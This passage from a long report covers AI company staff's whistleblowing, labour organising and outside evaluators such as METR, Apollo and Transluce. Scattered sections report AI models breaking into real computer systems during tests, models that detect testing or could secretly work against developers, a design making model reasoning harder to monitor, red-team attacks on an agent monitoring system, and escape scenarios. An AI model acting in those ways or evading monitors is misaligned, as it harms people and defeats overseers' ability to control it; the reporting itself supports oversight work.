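| Protected disclosure | They argued inside OpenAI for keeping models' reasoning visible | Any report of a suspected breach of law or a catastrophic danger |
| Employer's knowledge | OpenAI knew about at least some of their contact with outside groups | Whether the people who dismissed them knew of a protected report |
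| Harm | OpenAI dismissed all three | Nothing |
| Causal link | Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their contact with outside groups | Written reasons and managers' messages |
| Employer's defence | OpenAI says the three broke its policies more than once | The policies, the evidence and how OpenAI treated similar breaches |

The weakest part of the researchers' case is whether they made a protected disclosure. Their open letter cannot have led to the dismissals, because they wrote it afterwards. Their earlier campaign might qualify if, for example, they told a manager that Astra's design would breach OpenAI's published framework. They might also have a claim under SB 53 if they warned that the design created a specific and substantial danger of losing control of the model. As safety staff, they have a good argument that they were covered employees. But disagreeing with a research decision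 would not be enough alone.

Balesni and Korbak could lose even if they proved that OpenAI dismissed them for talking to METR. METR is neither a government body nor a manager with authority over them, so neither California law protects a report to it. Evaluators like METR now do some of the work people might expect of a regulator, but a worker who speaks frankly to an evaluator has much less protection than one who calls the Attorney General.

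If one of the three did make a protected report, its timing could help that researcher's case. Any report under section 1102.5 made on or after 3 July would fall within the 90 days before the dismissals, a period that includes much of the work on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could answer that a press article about Astra, not a complaint, prompted its investigation. The researchers would then want to know how it chose whose phones to inspect. California generally forbids employers from asking for access to staff's personal messages, except when investigating misconduct.

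OpenAI would also need separate evidence for each researcher. It might be able to justify dismissing Wang with logs from the executive's inbox, but those logs would not be evidence of what Korbak told METR.

### The Aschenbrenner and "adult mode" cases

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman. Silicon UK reported at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

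Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that he had earlier sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason it fired him. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, qualified the details with "at least according to Leopold".

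If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his case for retaliation looks stronger than the case that public information supports for Korbak, Balesni and Wang, because he describes a specific written warning and says a company official linked it to his dismissal. He would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the weak security he warned about broke a law. The AWPA would remove that requirement for warnings that someone could steal advanced AI.

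In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Her opposition would probably not be a protected disclosure unless she had warned that the product would break a law, such as one protecting children. If she had given such a warning, a court would need to examine the discrimination complaint and ask whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives for similar conduct.

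### Fear and trust

Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three have not published statements from colleagues who fell silent, though they would have little reason to come forward. Some evidence contradicts the broadest version of Wang's claim. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and no company is known to have dismissed anyone for signing it. OpenAI staff also kept talking to reporters after October, though anonymously.

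The claim is more convincing when limited to employees who work with outside evaluators, because they have to decide every day what to share, whereas signing a public letter reveals no secrets. Korbak says he lost his job over such decisions without learning which one was wrong. A colleague who takes over his role would be sensible to answer METR's questions briefly, avoid informal conversations and send everything to a lawyer first. METR would then learn less, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

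OpenAI argues that its work needs "a high degree of trust". Safety researchers see unreleased designs, security flaws and sometimes model weights. During the debate over the Right to Warn letter, Joshua Achiam warned that if researchers leak, product teams will stop inviting them to meetings. The company also had particular reason to worry in September 2026. Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the Journal's story on the chats, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

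Astra shows why the two arguments are hard to separate. If the reports are right, its design is valuable to competitors and also makes the model harder to monitor. Leaking the technical details could lead other companies to copy the design, which would make the safety problem worse. But outsiders need to know that the model's reasoning has become less visible, and a researcher could tell them that without explaining how the design works.

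The need for trust therefore justifies a strict rule against sharing designs, and dismissal for breaking it, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to give the dismissed researchers an explanation. OpenAI could tell each of them in writing which rule they broke and on what date, and tell the remaining staff what they may discuss with METR, without revealing anything about Astra. If its evidence is as strong as it says, this would do OpenAI little harm and would make it clearer to safety staff what they can safely say.

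## Petitions, refusals and unions

Collective pressure works when many staff take part and the company can't easily replace their skills. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers in a day, but it would struggle to dismiss several hundred. Unlike most whistleblowers, staff who sign a petition, refuse an assignment or form a union don't need secret evidence. They often object to a project's purpose or customer, so better testing would not satisfy them.

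Whistleblower laws rarely help workers who object to their company's military work, because such work is legal and doesn't count as a specific danger under those laws. In the United States, these workers have to rely on labour law instead.

### What section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and take part in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". The last of these matters most to AI staff because it applies even without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who were fired for walking out of a freezing workshop.

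The Act excludes independent contractors, government employees and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with real authority over other staff, such as the power to hire, discipline or direct them, whatever their job title. Courts also exclude managers who help to set company policy. Some senior researchers, who have the most influence over what a company builds, may therefore have no protection.

A protest must also concern the workers' interests as employees. The Supreme Court read this requirement fairly broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). It allowed staff to hand out leaflets on political questions such as the minimum wage, but added that some causes are too remote from the job. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied that limit in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). Two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. The Board decided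 that section 7 did not cover the call, because the nurses were worried about the patients, not their own working conditions.

Criticising the employer's product is even riskier. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute.

Suppose 200 employees in the skipped-test example write to management. Their protection might depend on which complaint they make:

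| Complaint | Likely protection under section 7 |
|---|---|
| The earlier launch date has staff working every weekend | Strong, because hours are a working condition |
| Staff may get the blame if the model fails after they approved it | Arguable, because it concerns their jobs as well as the product |
| The untested model could hurt the public | Weak, because public safety is not a working condition |

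A lawyer would probably tell them to mention the weekends in the letter, even if none of them would have written it for that reason.

A worker who suffers retaliation has six months to file a charge with the Board and generally can't sue the employer directly. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but can't fine the company.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known success of collective pressure in AI began in early 2018, when Google employees learned that their company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that Gizmodo made the contract public in March. Staff feared that the military would use the software to aim drone strikes.

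In April 2018, Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* reproduces their two demands, that Google cancel Project Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Software Ethics Casebook puts the number of signatories at nearly 4,000. They included dozens of senior engineers, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a companywide meeting. About a dozen employees resigned in May, and outside academics published a letter of support.

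Google gave way in June, telling staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Staff had asked for more on both points. Google completed the existing contract instead of cancelling it. Casilli (2018), an academic who had been among the first to sign the letter of support, pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that the company still intended to work with the military.

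After Google left Project Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. The campaign changed Google's policy for about seven years, until the company removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025.

By then staff had also lost some of their means of organising. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), by the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan, cites Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven. Laura Nolan says that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the revolt, and that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry have since weakened employees' leverage and made it harder to organise.

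### The dismissals over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees in the group No Tech for Apartheid occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They wanted Google to drop the contract and to stop what they described as the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence.

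Police arrested nine protesters that evening. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. Google said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. Pichai told staff the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board. The harassment claim connected their case to working conditions, but their main demand concerned a customer. Their method was also a problem because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that strikers who seize an employer's premises can lose the protection of the National Labor Relations Act. A short, quiet sit-in is easier to defend than an occupation of an executive's office. As of early December 2026, no decision ordering Google to rehire the workers is publicly known, and Google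 still has the contract.

Other staff chose the less risky method of signing a letter. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its workforce, urged the company to end its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The letter became public three months later. Microsoft also dismissed employees who had protested its work for an Israeli military unit.

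### Letters about Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on limits for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously given only to foreign companies.

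Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI supported it in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same two uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. A joint letter made sense because the Pentagon had found other suppliers after Maven. The letter began with about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* on military AI later put the total at nearly a thousand. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

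OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. At least one senior employee resigned. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. This is the clearest concession anyone won in the dispute, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, so pressure from staff may not have been the main cause.

In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They signed in a personal capacity, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The brief was mostly about how blacklisting Anthropic could damage American industry, a subject on which employees and their companies could agree.

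Google's staff had less success with their own employer. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that hundreds of them asked Pichai on 27 April to refuse all classified military work. They argued that only this could guarantee that Google's AI would not contribute to serious harm. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* counts about 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google signed the deal anyway that week and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

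Under Google's contract with the Pentagon, the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that got in the way of lawful use.

A DeepMind researcher said the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, far fewer than in 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had grown from about 85,000 employees to about 190,000 over the same period, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. Opposition may have been wider than this suggests, since the researcher also said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal or the letter.

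### A few people who are hard to replace

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had expected petitions to fail. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he explains that Google had already ignored a large one, and he guessed that the company would not much mind losing 100 ordinary engineers. A few star employees matter far more to an AI company. Turner thought that ten of them, or Jeff Dean alone, might be enough to stop a deal.

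Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could offer the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff, and by Turner's account nothing further happened before Google signed. Turner persuaded Dean to join the court brief but does not believe Dean used his position to oppose Google's own contract. Turner then resigned.

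So nobody tested the theory. Dean left that summer to found a company, and he said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues, which suggests that Dean did have leverage. It is hard to get such people to act because they have the most to lose and usually have close ties to the executives they would be threatening. Turner acknowledges that readers can't check the private conversations his essay describes.

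### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office want a more durable form of influence. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the CWU and a second union, Unite, on behalf of about 1,000 people. Only union members took part in that vote. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, this would be the first union at a frontier AI company. The workers made four main demands:

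- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Defense Department and the Israeli military;
- the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics body;
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The rules allowed 20 working days for the talks, a period the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

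About 1,200 of DeepMind's London staff were due to vote at the beginning of December. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the unions would win if more people voted yes than no. Unions are also approaching Google's other British staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices.

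Winning the vote would not give DeepMind's staff what they most want, a right to bargain over which contracts the company accepts. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) quotes a Google statement that it had refused to bargain "collectively on pay, hours and holiday". DeepMind now argues that staff can negotiate only on such matters and not on contracts. It is right about compulsory bargaining, which under British law covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists exactly those subjects. American employers also generally don't have to bargain over which products they make or who buys them.

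The unions would therefore have to use pressure to win the ethical demands. The CWU has spoken of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters. A right to refuse certain projects concerns the employees' own duties, so it should meet that test more easily than a demand to cancel a contract with Israel.

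Steinhorn's sources, who support the union, believe they have the bargaining power, because DeepMind fears losing researchers and has made no layoffs for years. Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to them. Other staff told Fortune that automation was already weakening their position. The organisers partly agree, and want a union in place before the company can say that AI is able to replace them.

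Google's one reported concession so far is on a different subject, a clause in a DeepMind employment contract that banned disparaging the company for life. Sofia Liguori, an engineer and union supporter, published the contract. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her resignation over military contracts. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause for existing staff. OpenAI had dropped a similar clause two years earlier, also after publicity.

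### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the workers wanted the US government to help build the tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and a petition to one employer can't solve that problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating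 but can't trust one another to do so.

Unlike the Maven letter, this one had management's support. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An engineer who signed took much less risk than one who signed against the Pentagon deal, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would defy their employer.

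In September Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Both also promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, according to *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026). The letter may have made this easier for them, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development in June, OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter, and Jacob Coxon resigned shortly before Amodei spoke.

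### Researchers' influence on company politics

Axios reported on 2 October 2026 that a small group of top researchers had gained unusual power over their companies' policies, including their politics. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarises the findings. Competition for talent had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers had obtained favourable share terms and considerable freedom to speak in public.

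OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned plans to put another $25 million into politics. He had backed Leading the Future, a network of political groups that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to an opposing group, Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want stricter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

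Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing, so the employees' money could hardly have threatened it. If the employees did influence Brockman, it was more likely because OpenAI needed to keep them, though he may also have had other reasons.

### Data labellers and content moderators

AI companies also depend on people who label training data, rate a model's answers and screen out violent or abusive material. Most work for outside contractors, often in poorer countries. In January 2023, Time reported that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI, through a firm called Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

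Outsourced workers have a far weaker bargaining position than researchers. Their employer can often train a replacement quickly, and the AI company can move the work to another contractor or country. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues. When Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023, more than 180 moderators sued Meta and its contractors, alleging that they had been unfairly dismissed and that the firm taking over the work had refused to hire them. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union.

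Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did not employ the moderators, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that their case could go ahead.

Better-educated contractors in the United States have had similar trouble. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who rated and improved Gemini's answers for the contractor GlobalLogic had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the job losses were retaliation. Google said GlobalLogic was the employer and was responsible for the workers' conditions.

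Section 7 suits these American labellers better than the researchers who opposed Maven, because low pay and distressing material are plainly working conditions. But the right to organise is less useful to workers whom the client can easily replace. Labellers may also not know which company or product their work is for, which makes it hard to object to its purpose.

### Who should decide

Critics of staff campaigns object that voters choose a government to decide how the country defends itself, and that a few thousand well-paid, unelected engineers have no mandate to overrule it. During the Pentagon dispute, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He was apparently referring to Anthropic, but the same argument applies to staff. People who admire the Maven campaign might feel differently about staff refusals if engineers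 with other politics refused to work on vaccines.

One reply is that workers who refuse to do a job are not setting policy, since the Pentagon continued with Maven after Google left. Executives who accept military contracts are not elected either, and without pressure from staff they would make the decision alone. The standard of "any lawful purpose" also does not always reflect a democratic choice. Legal experts told Nolan that existing law does not prohibit American agencies from buying personal data from brokers and analysing it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. Liguori adds that regulation will fail unless workers can speak up, since they see what the technology can do before anyone else.

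This reply works well for petitions and for an individual's right to refuse, but less well for Turner's plan, which depended on people so valuable that Google could not carry on without them. Political donations raise the same worry. Mission Local reports that five Anthropic employees gave a combined $2.2 million, a sum few other workers could match, to Public First, a group on the safety side of the AI debate. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to groups including a pro-Trump one, so staff are neither the only unelected people trying to influence AI policy nor the richest.

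The demands at DeepMind differ in the same way. If Google granted employees a right to refuse projects, it could still sell AI to the Pentagon as long as enough of them were willing to do the work. A ban on all military use would make that choice for their colleagues and for customers too. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers at first told staff that unions were undemocratic. A ballot in which 1,200 people have one vote each is a good answer to that objection for the staff, but it gives the public no say.

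## Watchdog groups founded by former employees

Some former employees of AI companies have used their knowledge of how the companies work to found groups that check them from outside. METR tests models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works out how to audit AI companies. The AI Futures Project forecasts where the technology is heading, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI does to workers and communities. Their work differs from that of AIWI and Psst, which advise individual insiders.

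### METR

After leaving OpenAI, Beth Barnes built the team that became METR. The team began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had founded. It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for assessing models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they charge for a model's use.

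METR is best known for measuring "time horizons". It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long the tasks take people when the model's success rate falls to half. It also reviews companies' risk reports. For one such review of Anthropic in October 2025, METR used unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In autumn 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

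In early 2026, four companies gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR's work has changed what the public knows, in one case by prompting a company to recheck its own records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others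 as serious. It might eventually have discovered the gap without preparing evidence for METR.

METR's criticism has also led to corrections. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, and it expected the company to revise the public report.

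### Three groups without inside access

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. AVERI designs standards for audits and tries to persuade governments, insurers and investors to demand them, but it does not conduct audits itself. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Its funders included the foundation Coefficient Giving and current and former employees of AI companies.

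Brundage and his co-authors have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors spend a limited time on a company's systems and see some private information. At the fourth, the checks would be strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty, even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. Under their proposal, all frontier developers would start at the first level and the most advanced ones would soon reach the second, because the higher levels need tools that nobody has built yet. AVERI has so far influenced the debate about audits, but no company is publicly known to have changed a decision because of it.

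Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, and it runs on donations and grants. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario describing how AI might take over AI research and then escape human control. The team tested its ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises and asked more than 100 people for comments. The work required no access to company systems, and anyone can compare its dated predictions with events. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but no particular decision is known to have followed from it.

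Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, a year after losing her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Its researchers study AI with the people it affects, so they depend little on what companies agree to show them. DAIR supported the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label data and moderate content in Kenya, Venezuela, Germany and elsewhere chose their own research questions, investigated their workplaces and published the results. Much of what the public knew about these jobs had come from journalists and academics. The inquiry had no power to make companies answer the workers' questions.

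### Moving evaluators inside

DAIR can ask data labellers about their pay, but nobody outside a company can tell how an unreleased model behaved in training. Until recently, external evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo points out that OpenAI's July breach arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

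An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a company's systems and staff is similar to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, who have company equipment and office space. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

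A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR also plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring.

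Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, differs from the other groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a supplier that reports mainly to its customer provides little independent oversight.

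Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements from start to finish:

1. **Choosing the team.** OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
2. **Getting access.** For six weeks from early December, the team can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw reasoning. It can also read selected tests, records of past training runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are its written arguments that a model is safe enough.
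3. **Asking for more.** OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly.
4. **Showing OpenAI the draft.** OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
5. **Publishing.** Transluce controls the rest of the text, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. The committee receives the full report.

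OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before a report comes out. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which an attacker could exploit as soon as the report appeared, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise.

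The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
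| Company's control over reports | Can require redactions but not veto publication | Can request redactions of confidential facts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which questions they couldn't assess | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

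### Talking to employees

Apollo's agreement strictly limits its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns only from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

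OpenAI has some reason for the second rule, because an employee may be mistaken about a project they only partly understand. But the first rule prevents staff from using Apollo as a confidential channel. In the skipped-test example, a product engineer not on such a list could not tell the evaluators about the changed launch date without the company finding out. The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang had already given OpenAI's staff a reason to be careful with outside evaluators.

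Embedded evaluators might learn about the skipped tests without anyone telling them. A team with METR's access at Anthropic could probably find the eight-week plan and the test logs. It could then publish its conclusion, even if the company removed the details. Under Transluce's terms, the team could warn the Safety and Security Committee before the launch but probably not the public, because the model would still be internal-only.

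### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but it had agreed to do the review before the announcement, on worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication.

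The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the 186-page risk report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims behind that estimate, including that the models probably can't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

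Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. The criticism matters for later models because any safety that comes from limited abilities will disappear as models improve.

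Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that could have silenced it. The episode is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves under pressure, because the review supported its main conclusion and a veto would have embarrassed the company if it became known. A finding of high risk just before an important launch would be a harder test.

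The first results of the deeper access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

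The review that Anthropic could have blocked therefore appeared in full, while the one based on deeper access appeared without most of its best evidence. METR had seen more secrets, and a method that speeds up AI research would be valuable to any competitor, so the omissions do not mean that Anthropic became less cooperative. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot repeat the assessment either, because its main evidence is secret. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

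METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. NPR reports that METR's findings on research speed alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation.

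### The White House accord

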